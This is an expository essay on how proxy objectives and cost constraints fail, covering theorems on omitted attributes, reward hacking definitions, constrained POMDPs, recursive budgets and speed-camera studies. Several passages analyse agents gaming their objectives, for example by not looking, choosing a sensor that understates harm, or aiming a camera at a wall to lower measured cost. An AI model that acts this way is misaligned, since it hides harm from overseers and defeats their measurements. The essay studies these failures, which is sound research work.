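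Other methods use evidence from outside the objective. The 2024 study of learned constraints trains a cost function on labelled examples of behaviour. The cost depends on earlier events as well as the current state, because the designer's description of the state may omit details that matter. For instance, a vase that survived four knocks may break on the fifth. Ray and colleagues also mention work that infers preferences from how people have arranged a place. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. In Safety Gym, the vase's position would give the robot no such evidence, because the simulator places the vase at random.

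## Why leaving a harm out of the objective can make it worse

In Safety Gym, a robot does not have to hit the uncounted vase to reach its goal. In many real tasks, though, preventing an uncounted harm takes time, money or space that could also go toward the counted goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this competition for resources and work out when it leaves the person who set the objective worse off.

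### The model and its two theorems

A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and a person cares about all of them. Her utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute, so a harm is listed as its absence (clear aisles, for example, rather than blocked ones). Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i must also be at or above a floor b_i.

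The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those J. The machine moves the world through a sequence of feasible states in which the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the sequence.

By their first theorem, if the state settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy couldn't have been at its maximum.

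That may do no damage if the floor is tolerable. The second theorem is about when it does. Its condition is that, ignoring the floors, the set of states that C allows and that are worth at least u to the person is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. A change that goes far enough in any direction then either violates C or leaves her utility below u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every such proxy and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that her utility ends at u or lower.

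If the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy value. Lowering the unmentioned attribute slightly in that state and raising a mentioned one slightly gives a state with a higher proxy value than any in the set. This new state is feasible if the floor on the unmentioned attribute is low enough. A machine that keeps raising the proxy must pass the set's highest proxy value, after which it can only be in states worth less than u. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set isn't compact for some u, there is a proxy and a route along which utility keeps returning to at least u, however far the machine goes.

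The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the extra resources that increase uses. If returns diminish, so that sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the set is compact, provided that U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and the resources needed for each extra unit of an attribute never fall close to zero.

### Twelve hours of crew time

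Suppose a warehouse crew has 12 hours a day for picking orders, checking the shelving and clearing the aisles. It spends 3 hours on each job and is idle for the other 3. Every job must get at least 0.1 hours. The manager values the day at ln s₁ + ln s₂ + ln s₃, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the hours spent on the three jobs in that order, so each extra hour on a job is worth less than the one before. She forgets the aisles and tells a scheduling program to maximize ln s₁ + ln s₂.

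| Schedule | Picking | Shelving | Aisles | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Idle hours used up | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.01 | 4.11 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| Best for the manager | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

While idle hours remain, the proxy and the utility rise together, and the program comes close to the best schedule. After that, every extra hour for picking and shelving is taken from the aisles. The manager remains better off than at the start until the aisles get less than about 0.87 hours. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't show her the decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in utility in a simulated content recommender with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), whichever two the proxy included.

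The program could also cut the aisles to six minutes first and use the idle hours later. Utility would then drop to 0.68 before recovering to 1.26. The theorems cover both routes because they concern only where optimization ends.

A safety constraint on shelf checks doesn't protect the aisles. Suppose the manager rewards picking alone and requires at least 4 hours of shelf checks. The program schedules 7.9 hours of picking, 4 of shelf checks and 0.1 on the aisles, for a utility of 1.15. Without the constraint, it would cut both safety jobs to the 0.1-hour minimum, for a utility of −2.14. So the constraint helps a great deal. It doesn't cover the neglect of the aisles, but it doesn't displace harm there either, since they get 0.1 hours with or without it. The constraint could displace harm only if the unconstrained program would have left the aisles more than the minimum, for instance because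 it stopped early.

### What the result depends on

The result depends on the floor. If the aisles had to get at least one hour, the program would end with 5.5, 5.5 and 1, for a utility of 3.41, which is above the starting value. Compactness holds in both versions, so the manager can't use it to predict whether she will lose. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) makes this objection and adds that compactness also excludes cases where a proxy clearly does damage. Neth's example passes the utility through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. Optimizing the proxy still ends in a worse state, but compactness fails.

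Both points are right, though the second is about what the theorem explains, not whether it's true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees losses of any size, which are impossible if there is a limit to how bad things can get. But a person can still lose a lot within that limit, so Neth proposes other conditions. One builds on the idea that the best feasible states don't have every unmentioned attribute at its minimum. In the warehouse, the best schedule gives the aisles 4 hours, so a program that ends up giving them 0.1 can't have found it.

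The result also requires diminishing returns, meaning that more of one attribute eventually stops making up for less of another. If the manager valued every hour equally, utility would rise from 9 to 12 as the idle hours disappeared, then stay at 12 as the aisles lost hours. Few people would accept that trade when the lost hours lead to injuries, so the assumption seems reasonable for most harms.

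The attributes must also draw on the same resources. If a separate crew had three hours for the aisles, the program could not move those hours and would stop at 4.5, 4.5 and 3 hours.

Reducing one harm can also reduce another. Suppose that people who pick orders and check shelves tidy up as they go, so each hour of either job does as much for the aisles as 15 minutes of clearing. The program still cuts clearing to six minutes, but the aisles now get the equivalent of 0.1 + 0.25 × 11.9, or about 3.1 hours. Utility rises from 3.70 at the start to 4.69, close to the best possible 4.73. The theorem assumes that floors are fixed, but here the floor under the third attribute rises with the other two. Even a spillover of four minutes per hour would leave the manager no worse off than at the start. Spillovers like this are the mechanism behind a diffusion of benefits. If picking orders littered the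 aisles instead, the aisles would get worse even while the crew still had idle hours.

Finally, the theorems describe a machine that never stops optimizing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens as an agent becomes more capable while its objective, which scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them, stays fixed. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe because serious damage takes skill. For example, a coding agent for an energy grid would need considerable competence just to get a software change accepted. But a highly capable agent reaches outcomes far from anything the designer had in mind, and she would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about her preferences to rule out the bad ones.

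Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes, not just harmless ones. In the warehouse, that means stopping the program when the idle hours run out, at a utility of 4.11. The manager could find that point by watching the idle hours, but real tasks seldom have such a clear signal. If the program had cut the aisles first, stopping early would have left her worse off than letting it finish.

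### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attribute to the proxy may not be enough to fix the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that rise with every attribute the person cares about but trade them off differently than she does. It shows that, when the feasible states are bounded, some such proxy takes her utility down to a given level if and only if there is a state at or below that level on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one attribute can rise only if another falls. For example, if an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, some proxy that values both leads it to give up satisfaction completely.

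The effect depends on how far off the weight is. If the scheduling program gives the aisles half their proper weight, they get 2.4 hours and utility is 4.01, close to the best. At a tenth of the proper weight, they get 0.57 hours and utility is 2.93, lower than at the start. The worst frontier schedule, with 11.8 hours on one job, has a utility of −2.14, lower than when the proxy left out the aisles.

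Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown training is likely to produce them. In another of their models, which has continuous states, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how closely the agent's values match the human ones. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the worst possible state, and they concede that training wouldn't naturally produce it. The restaurant example is more worrying because people do misjudge how to weigh one good against another.

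An objective can also fail by valuing something too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world in which an agent must pass through an unpleasant state, with a reward of −1, to reach a state with a large reward M. It must then spend a long time in a state with a reward of zero. Suppose the proxy gives the unpleasant state a reward of M/20 because it leads somewhere good. If the wait is long enough, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying in the unpleasant state forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Such errors can come from human choices. If someone who dislikes vegetables picks them over ice cream for her health, a program that learns from her choices can conclude that she enjoys them.

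### Paying for the work that can be measured

Economists had analysed a similar problem among employees decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills. Piece rates in a factory raise a similar worry, because workers may produce more goods of lower quality or neglect the machines.

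In their model, an agent divides effort between tasks at some personal cost, and the employer pays a wage that depends on measured results. Suppose that only the first of two tasks is measurable and the agent doesn't mind risk. The best rate of pay for the first task is then

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost to the agent of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task becomes costly as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for the measured one. With invented values of B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the rate is 6 instead of 10. If doing one task makes the other easier, so that the ratio is −0.5, the rate is 14. (For an agent who dislikes risk, the formula also divides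 by a factor that grows with the noise in the measurement.)

In some cases, it is best to pay nothing extra for measured results. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose work is worthless to the homeowner without some care that she can't measure, even if she can measure whether the work finishes on time. A fixed wage works in their model because they assume that people put in some effort without incentive pay. A reinforcement learner with a constant reward has no reason to prefer useful behaviour to any other, so the advice to weaken the incentive applies less well to machines than the diagnosis does.

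Two of their other suggestions apply better here. An employer can restrict what the agent may do instead of paying for what it should do, which they find most useful when performance is hard to measure. She can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which has the same effect as the separate aisle crew, but someone still has to be willing to do the unmeasured job well.

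### When a proxy can't mislead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look at where optimization ends, but a proxy could also mislead along the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two functions. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and an increase in one can never mean a decrease in the other.

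A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, and it either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. So leaving something out is sometimes safe, particularly when cleaning one room doesn't reduce how much the robot can clean elsewhere.

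The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine days in ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

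The theorem also applies to costs, since a cost is a reward with the opposite sign. If the recorded cost covers 20% of the harm in every situation, it ranks all policies as the true harm does, and the designer only has to scale the budget. If coverage is uneven, there will usually be two policies where the more harmful one has the lower recorded cost, like routes A and B in the first section's warehouse.

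Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. A robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy ignores climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) addresses a different problem, which is that in many realistic cases the proxy is wildly wrong in certain states. Its definition requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. An optimized policy then counts as hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the current crew schedule is the reference, ending at 1.26 counts as hacking and ending at 3.41 doesn't, although the proxy is hackable in the stricter sense in both cases.

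### Holding the rest fixed, or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In one, the machine refers to the full state and leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the person does. The scheduling program would stop at 4.5, 4.5 and 3, with a utility of 4.11. But the program has to hold fixed attributes that nobody listed, and impact penalties face the same difficulty.

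The other remedy lets the person revise the proxy, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help without further assumptions, because the machine might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can react, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it uses for mentioned ones. If she names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, every small gain in the proxy then also benefits her. This guarantee holds only near the current state, so the machine must change the world slowly enough for her to react. It must also not interfere with her ability to revise the proxy.

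Together, the two remedies lead to the best state. The person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, the machine holds the others fixed, and she repeats this as the state changes. In the warehouse, sensitivity is 1/s, so at 4.5, 4.5 and 3 hours she names the aisles and one other job, and the program splits their 7.5 hours evenly. Utility rises from 4.11 to 4.15. After another round with the job that still has 4.5 hours and one of the others, utility is within 0.01 of the best possible value.

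*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more recent guarantee of this kind. It proves that the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy, so the repaired reward isn't hackable in the looser sense.

To revise the proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, the person has to see the whole state, including the attributes the proxy leaves out. The manager can name the aisles only if she knows they are getting too little time. If she left them out because nobody measures them, rather than because she forgot them, she doesn't have the information she needs to revise the proxy.

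## Costs that depend on a state the agent cannot see

The warehouse manager couldn't revise her objective without knowing the state of the aisles, and an agent can also lack information it needs. A delivery robot at the entrance to a corridor may not know whether anyone is inside, and the harm it does by driving in depends on that. Its designer can penalize it for the harm that occurs, for the harm it expects, or for what its sensors show. Under some of these rules, the robot does better if it doesn't find out whether the corridor is occupied.

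### States, observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations to the decision process of the first section. The state s still determines the rewards, the costs and what happens next, but the agent sees only an observation o, whose probabilities depend on the state. It must choose actions based on its history, which is everything it has done and observed so far. A constrained POMDP also has a cost c(s,a) and a budget for the expected total cost. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik, 2022) reviews several medical uses, including a breast cancer screening plan that limits the number of mammograms and a treatment plan for opioid use in which a wearable device measures a patient's cravings imperfectly.

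The agent can condense its history into a belief B(s), the probability of each state given what it has done and observed. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

B′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · B(s)

T gives the probability of each next state, and Z gives the probability of each observation. Suppose a person is in the corridor on 10% of trips, and the robot's camera is right 90% of the time. If the camera reports a person, the robot's belief that someone is there rises from 0.1 to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, because false alarms are as common as correct ones. If it reports an empty corridor, the belief falls to about 0.01.

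### Averaging the cost over a correct belief

The expected cost under the belief is

C(B,a) = Σ_s B(s)·c(s,a)

If driving in on a person does 1 unit of harm, entering the corridor with a belief of 0.5 costs 0.5, whether or not anyone is there. Single trips are therefore charged wrongly, but the errors cancel out. Let h be the history at some step. The agent knows nothing beyond h, so once h is fixed, its action gives no further information about the state, and

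E[c(s,a)] = E[ E[c(s,a) | h] ] = E[ Σ_s B(s)·c(s,a) ]

The left side is the expected true harm and the right side is the expected recorded cost. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) states this result for total costs, carrying it over from an earlier proof about rewards. In the terms of the first section, coverage is complete on average, even though nobody observes the harm itself.

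Ignorance doesn't help the robot under this rule. As in the first warehouse, suppose the robot earns 9 for taking the corridor and 6 for the detour, with a budget of 0.05 units of harm per trip. Suppose it can also look through a window first, without losing time or reward, and see whether anyone is there. Without looking, each crossing counts as 0.1 units of harm, so the robot can cross on only half of its trips and earns 7.5 on average. If it looks, it can cross whenever the corridor is empty, without harm, and earn 8.7 on average. A robot that looks can always act as if it hadn't, so this information never lowers its best reward. If looking took time, the robot might skip it, but its recorded harm would still include the risk it took.

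But the robot that looks has used none of its budget. It can raise its reward to 8.85 by also driving in on half of the occasions when it sees a person. The average cost is then 0.05, which the constraint allows.

### A violation that depends on what the agent believes

A designer might prefer to count only the risks the robot knew about. For example, the designer might record a violation only if the robot enters the corridor while it believes the chance of a person being there is above 0.2, and allow no violations.

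| Behaviour | Reward | Trips with a recorded violation | Trips with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, and detours if it sees a person | 8.7 | none | none |
| Looks, and always crosses | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| Never looks, and always crosses | 9 | none | 10% |

The robot that never looks has a belief of 0.1 on every trip, so it never triggers the rule, and it does harm in 10% of its crossings. The robot that looks has to detour on 10% of its trips and earns 0.3 less per trip, so it would sacrifice up to that much reward to avoid looking.

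Here, whether the rule covers a crossing depends on what the robot knows, not where it is. Crossing past a person counts only if the robot has looked. If the robot would have looked without the rule but doesn't look with it, the rule has moved the harm from crossings that would count to crossings that don't.

The total harm can also rise. Suppose a robot that has seen a person can steer around her, which does 0.2 units of harm and earns a reward of 8, while a robot that drives in blindly and hits her loses time and earns 7. Without a constraint, the robot looks and steers, for an average reward of 8.9 and an average harm of 0.02. Under the rule, entering the corridor after seeing a person is a violation, so a robot that looks has to detour when it sees someone, and it earns 8.7 on average. A robot that doesn't look earns 8.8, so the rule makes the robot stop looking. Average harm rises from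 0.02 to 0.1 per trip, while recorded violations stay at zero.

The threshold does limit the harm. If the robot's beliefs are correct and it never triggers the rule, it can meet a person on at most 20% of its crossings. A designer who chose 0.2 may have accepted that risk, in which case the mistake is to read zero violations as zero harm. She could also set the threshold below 0.1. A robot that doesn't look would then always have to detour and would earn 6, so it would have a good reason to look.

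But the robot may not look very carefully. With a threshold of 0.05, its best choice is a camera that misses 47% of people and never gives a false alarm. When this camera reports nothing, the robot's belief that someone is there is exactly 0.05, so it may cross. It earns 8.84, more than the 8.7 it would earn with perfect sight, and causes harm on 4.7% of trips.

Whether looking changes the average recorded cost depends on how that cost varies with the belief. Looking leaves the average belief at 0.1 but moves each individual belief to 0 or 1. A cost equal to the belief therefore averages 0.1 per crossing whether or not the robot looks. If the designer uses the square of the belief, perhaps to be strict about high risks, a blind crossing has a cost of 0.01, but crossings after a look average 0.1, so looking makes the same behaviour appear ten times worse. With the square root, a blind crossing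 has a cost of 0.32 and crossings after a look still average 0.1, so looking lowers the recorded cost. A designer who wants the robot to look could use such a curve, but the record would then overstate the harm from blind crossings.

### Wrong models and costs computed from readings

The argument that errors cancel out requires the robot's belief to be correct, but the robot computes that belief with a model of its sensors, which may be wrong. Suppose that in dim light the camera detects only half of the people in the corridor, but the model assumes that it detects all of them. After an empty reading, the robot believes the chance of a person is zero, when it is really 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. The expected cost under this belief is zero, even though the robot can still cause harm.

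If the robot also has an accurate laser scanner and can choose which instrument to use, it can exploit the error. It detours on 10% of trips and earns 8.7 with the scanner, compared with 5% and 8.85 with the camera. The recorded cost is zero in both cases, so a robot that maximizes its reward uses the camera and does 0.05 units of harm per trip. This is still half the harm of a robot with no constraint, but none of it is recorded, and maximizing reward has led the robot to choose the sensor whose model most understates the harm.

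Basing the robot's cost on what actually happened avoids this, because the record then includes the 5% of trips with harm, whatever the robot believed. Hogewind and colleagues met a related problem when they trained agents on images. They could have set the multiplier using a network that learned to predict future cost, but its predictions were biased enough to prevent the agents from learning safe policies, and the usual corrections didn't help. They used the real cost of each training episode instead, which worked in nearly all of their tasks. In the hardest task, the cost stayed slightly above the limit until they made the multiplier adjust faster.

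A simulator can provide the real cost, but outside one, someone has to supply it. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that a safety detector exists, possibly a combination of several sensors, and train a model to predict its output from images. The agent then learns to avoid what the detector would flag, so its training doesn't count any harm the detector misses.

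A designer can also compute the cost from the camera image alone, without using beliefs. A robot that controls the camera can then lower its measured cost by pointing the camera at the wall, much as the gardening agent gained from its bucket.

Noise alone is less harmful. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* uses a 49-cell grid in which each step in an unsafe cell costs 1. The agent gets the reading "unsafe" 92% of the time in an unsafe cell and 2% of the time in any other cell. The experiment uses the true cost, but if it counted "unsafe" readings instead, a true discounted cost of C over an episode would be recorded as 0.2 + 0.9·C, where the 0.2 comes from false alarms. To keep the recorded cost at the limit of 0.692, the agent would have to reduce the true cost to about 0.55. The constraint would be stricter than one on the true cost,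 and the agent couldn't exploit the noise, because no action changes how often the readings are wrong.

### When a limit on the average allows a known harm

The robot that drove in on a person it had seen was meeting its constraint. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker et al., 2023) shows that such behaviour results from how a constrained POMDP sets its limit, and that changing the algorithm cannot remove it.

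Their example is a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would do 10 units of damage to the rover's wheels. The budget for expected cost is 5. The rover can take tunnel B immediately, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 5. Or it can drive up to the tunnels first and get a reading of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time. Taking tunnel A then gives a reward of 12, with an expected cost of 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The two readings are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which is within the budget, and no other policy earns as much.

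So the best policy sends the rover into tunnel A after a rocky reading, even though the rover has used none of its budget of 5, the expected damage is 8 units, and tunnel B would have kept it within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction, and it would happen in half of all runs.

They trace it to the failure of optimal substructure, the property that the best solution to a problem contains the best solution to each of its parts. The best action after a rocky reading depends on the cost of what the rover would have done after a clear one. The rover may go through A at a cost of 8 only because the other branch costs 2, even though that branch can no longer happen once the rover has its reading. A rover that recalculated its plan at that point with a budget of 5 would choose B. In their simulation, a rover that recalculated at every step stayed within the limit but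 earned only about 6, while taking B from the start would have earned 10.

Ho and colleagues therefore impose the limit after every history, not just at the start:

W(h_t) + γᵗ·V(B_t) ≤ budget

W(h_t) is the expected cost so far given the history, V(B_t) is the expected cost from now on, and γ is the discount factor. The rover can track the constraint as a remaining budget, subtracting the expected cost of each action and then dividing by γ. After a rocky reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 and the remaining budget is 5, so the rover can't take A. The rover can still hit rocks, but only when it had reason to think the risk was acceptable. Optimal substructure holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, whereas the ordinary constraint often requires randomizing.

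They compared their algorithm with one that finds nearly optimal policies for the ordinary constraint. Their algorithm had no violations, meaning that the remaining budget never fell below zero during a run.

| Problem | Budget | Violations, ordinary | Reward, ordinary | Cost, ordinary | Reward, recursive | Cost, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 5 | 51% | 12.00 | 5.19 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
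| Tiger | 3 | 75% | −1.69 | 3.00 | −5.75 | 2.98 |
| Rock sampling, small | 1 | 51% | 10.43 | 0.51 | 6.52 | 0.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 1 | 41% | 11.98 | 1.00 | 11.77 | 0.95 |
| Rock sampling, large | 1 | 36% | 10.78 | 0.95 | 6.61 | 0.96 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 50% | 1.61 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.44 |

The ordinary algorithm's high violation rates mostly measure how far apart the two constraints are, because it was not designed to meet the recursive limit. In five of the six problems, the recursive constraint lowers the reward, sometimes by a lot, and changes when the harm happens, but the average cost stays about the same. The cost falls by a large amount only in the problem with three tunnels, because there the ordinary policy went through the rockiest tunnel 51% of the time even after seeing rocks, and the recursive policy never did.

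Whether that is worth the lost reward depends on what the cost represents. If it is fuel, a policy that goes over the limit in one run and under it in another is fine. If it is injuries, few people would accept a robot that drives at someone it has seen, even if it was careful on other days.

The recursive limit also brings back the reason not to look. If the corridor robot has a budget of 0.2 per trip, the ordinary constraint always lets it cross, since the average harm is only 0.1, and looking neither helps nor hurts. Under the recursive constraint, a robot that has seen a person expects 1 unit of harm from crossing, which exceeds its budget, so it must detour. A robot that hasn't looked expects 0.1 and may cross. This has the same effect as the belief threshold of 0.2, and the robot again gains 0.3 of reward by not looking. In the cave, too, the best policy under the recursive limit takes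 tunnel B without waiting for the reading. Unlike under the threshold rule, the record now contains the true average harm of 0.1 instead of zero, so the designer can at least see the harm. She can also restore the incentive to look by setting the budget below 0.1.

### Finding a policy that keeps to the budget

Even a small problem has infinitely many possible beliefs, so exact solutions are rarely practical. Helmeczi and colleagues lay a grid over the beliefs, treat each grid point as a state and solve the result as a linear program, an optimization with linear constraints. When they simulated the resulting policies, some exceeded the budget. Of the six earlier methods they list, only two guarantee a policy that stays within the budget. Their approach can also rule out randomized policies, which matters in medicine because doctors generally can't choose treatments at random for identical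 patients.

Jamgochian and colleagues instead search forward from the current belief, simulating sequences of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to a landmark. After each step, the planner reduces the budget by the expected cost under the belief, much as the recursive constraint does. If every manoeuvre stays within the budget it is given, the whole plan stays within the limit, even if the search stops early. But if a wrong sensor model made the expected cost too low, the remaining budget would be too large.

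For agents that observe images, Hogewind and colleagues learn a compact hidden state that predicts the next image, the reward and the cost. On one Safety Gym task, the box that the robot pushes blocks its camera. Their agent stayed within the cost limit but hardly got the box to its goal, while agents with other sensors got far more reward. Zhan and colleagues consider a limit on expected total cost too soft. They train a barrier function, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a policy to keep it positive. They report fewer violations during training than earlier methods, but acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee because of partial observability.

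The paper on finite-time guarantees, from October 2026, supplies one for agents that learn by trial and error, under an assumption about how quickly old information stops mattering. Its agent remembers only its last l actions and the observations around them, and computes its belief from those. Such a belief is slightly wrong. If each new observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fraction κ, the resulting error in the expected total reward or cost is at most

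2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

A policy that meets the limit according to the short memory can therefore exceed the real limit by up to this amount. The designer can compensate by tightening the limit by the same amount. The paper's algorithm, which adjusts a multiplier as usual, then comes close to the best reward and to meeting the limit, with errors that shrink as it runs longer and remembers more. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies the algorithm goes through, so any one of them, including the last, may exceed the limit.

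The bound is loose at the scale of their experiment. With γ = 0.9 and a memory of four steps, the longest they tried, the bound falls below the cost limit of 0.692 only if κ is above about 0.76. They didn't know κ and started without tightening the limit. A longer memory would help, but four steps already allow 800,000 different histories, and each further step multiplies that number by 20.

To show what the hidden state costs the agent, they calculated three reference policies for the grid, using full knowledge of how it works:

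| Reference policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, partial observation | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Unconstrained, partial observation | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Constrained, full observation | 4.162 | 0.692 |

The first two values are approximate. With full observation, the agent earns 0.74 more reward at almost the same cost, since it can pass close to the unsafe cells without entering them. When it can't see its position, it tends to keep to the edge of the grid. Because the cost depends on the true cell, the agent's uncertainty lowers its reward, while the harm stays within the limit.

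The learned policies did worse. After 10,000 rounds, policies with a four-step memory averaged a reward of 3.329 and a cost of about 0.93, a third above the limit. With no memory beyond the current observation, the cost was about 1.37, nearly twice the limit. In a further test with a three-step memory, tightening the limit lowered both the real cost and the reward.

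## Speed cameras and driving beyond their range

The corridor robot sometimes gained by not knowing what was ahead, but with speed cameras the driver's knowledge causes the problem. A fixed camera measures speed at one point on a road, so a driver who knows where it is can slow down there and nowhere else. In the notation of the first section, coverage is close to 1 at that point and 0 along the rest of the road, so a fine may change where people speed as well as how much.

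British authorities deliberately make speed cameras easy to spot. According to Tang's *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017), they put up warning signs within a kilometre of each camera, and since 2002 they have painted the cameras bright yellow so that drivers don't brake at the last moment. They also put cameras where crashes cluster. Under the rules of the early 2000s, a site normally needed at least four fatal or serious-injury collisions per kilometre in three years. A camera at such a site can cover a good part of the harm on its road even though it covers very little of the road's length.

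### Braking and speeding up

The road safety researcher Rune Elvik gave the name "kangaroo effect" to the habit of slowing down near a camera and then speeding up to make up the lost time. *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback* (Marciano, Setter and Norman, 2015) cites two field studies in which the average speed 500 metres past the camera had returned to its level 500 metres before it. In one of them, about 80% of drivers were over the limit 500 metres past the camera.

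When drivers return to their earlier speed beyond a camera's range, the harm from their speeding is uncovered but not displaced, since they would presumably have driven that fast without the camera. The camera displaces harm only if it leads them to drive faster than they otherwise would have.

In *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior*, Amancio, Gadda and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Curitiba, Brazil. They fitted volunteers' cars with video cameras and a GPS receiver that logged speed every second. After excluding data affected by traffic jams, nearby traffic lights and other disturbances, they had 13 drivers, 116 trips and 16 speed cameras, all on main streets with a limit of 60 km/h.

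| Position | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 100 to 150 m before the camera | 50.9 |
| Within 25 m of the camera | 50.2 |
| 100 to 150 m after the camera | 51.6 |

Drivers slowed by 0.69 km/h (about 1.4%) at the camera, then sped up by 2.8%, ending slightly faster than they began. Amancio and colleagues call this the compensation effect.

Marciano and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a 1% rise in speed brings about 2% more injury crashes and 4% more fatal ones. By that rule, the risk of a fatal crash in Curitiba was about 5% lower at the camera than on the approach and nearly 6% higher after it. Whether total risk rose or fell would then depend on how far drivers kept up the higher speed, but the measurements stop 200 metres past the camera.

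But the evidence that they ended faster is weak. Amancio and colleagues compared about 400 one-second readings from each zone as if they were independent, although they came from 13 people, and even so the difference between the approach and the exit barely reached statistical significance. Most of the trips were also on downhill stretches, and on the flat ones drivers only returned to their approach speed, so the slope may explain why they ended faster. The average speed was also well under the limit everywhere, so few of these drivers had a fine to avoid.

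Amancio and colleagues cite an earlier Brazilian study in which 40% of drivers exceeded the limit 200 metres past a camera, compared with 33.6% on similar roads without one. That looks more like displacement, unless authorities had put the cameras on roads where people already drove faster.

### Crashes around British cameras

Crash records measure harm more directly than speed does. Tang collected the locations and installation dates of 2,548 fixed cameras, over 70% of those in Great Britain, and matched them to police records of collisions. Because camera sites are unusually dangerous, he compared changes at sites that had received a camera with changes at sites that received one later, rather than with changes on ordinary roads.

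Within 500 metres of the camera, collisions fell by 17% to 39%, depending on which factors he controlled for and which sites he included. Serious injuries fell by 28% to 55% and deaths by 58% to 68%. His preferred estimate is a 20% fall in collisions, or 1.13 fewer per camera per year.

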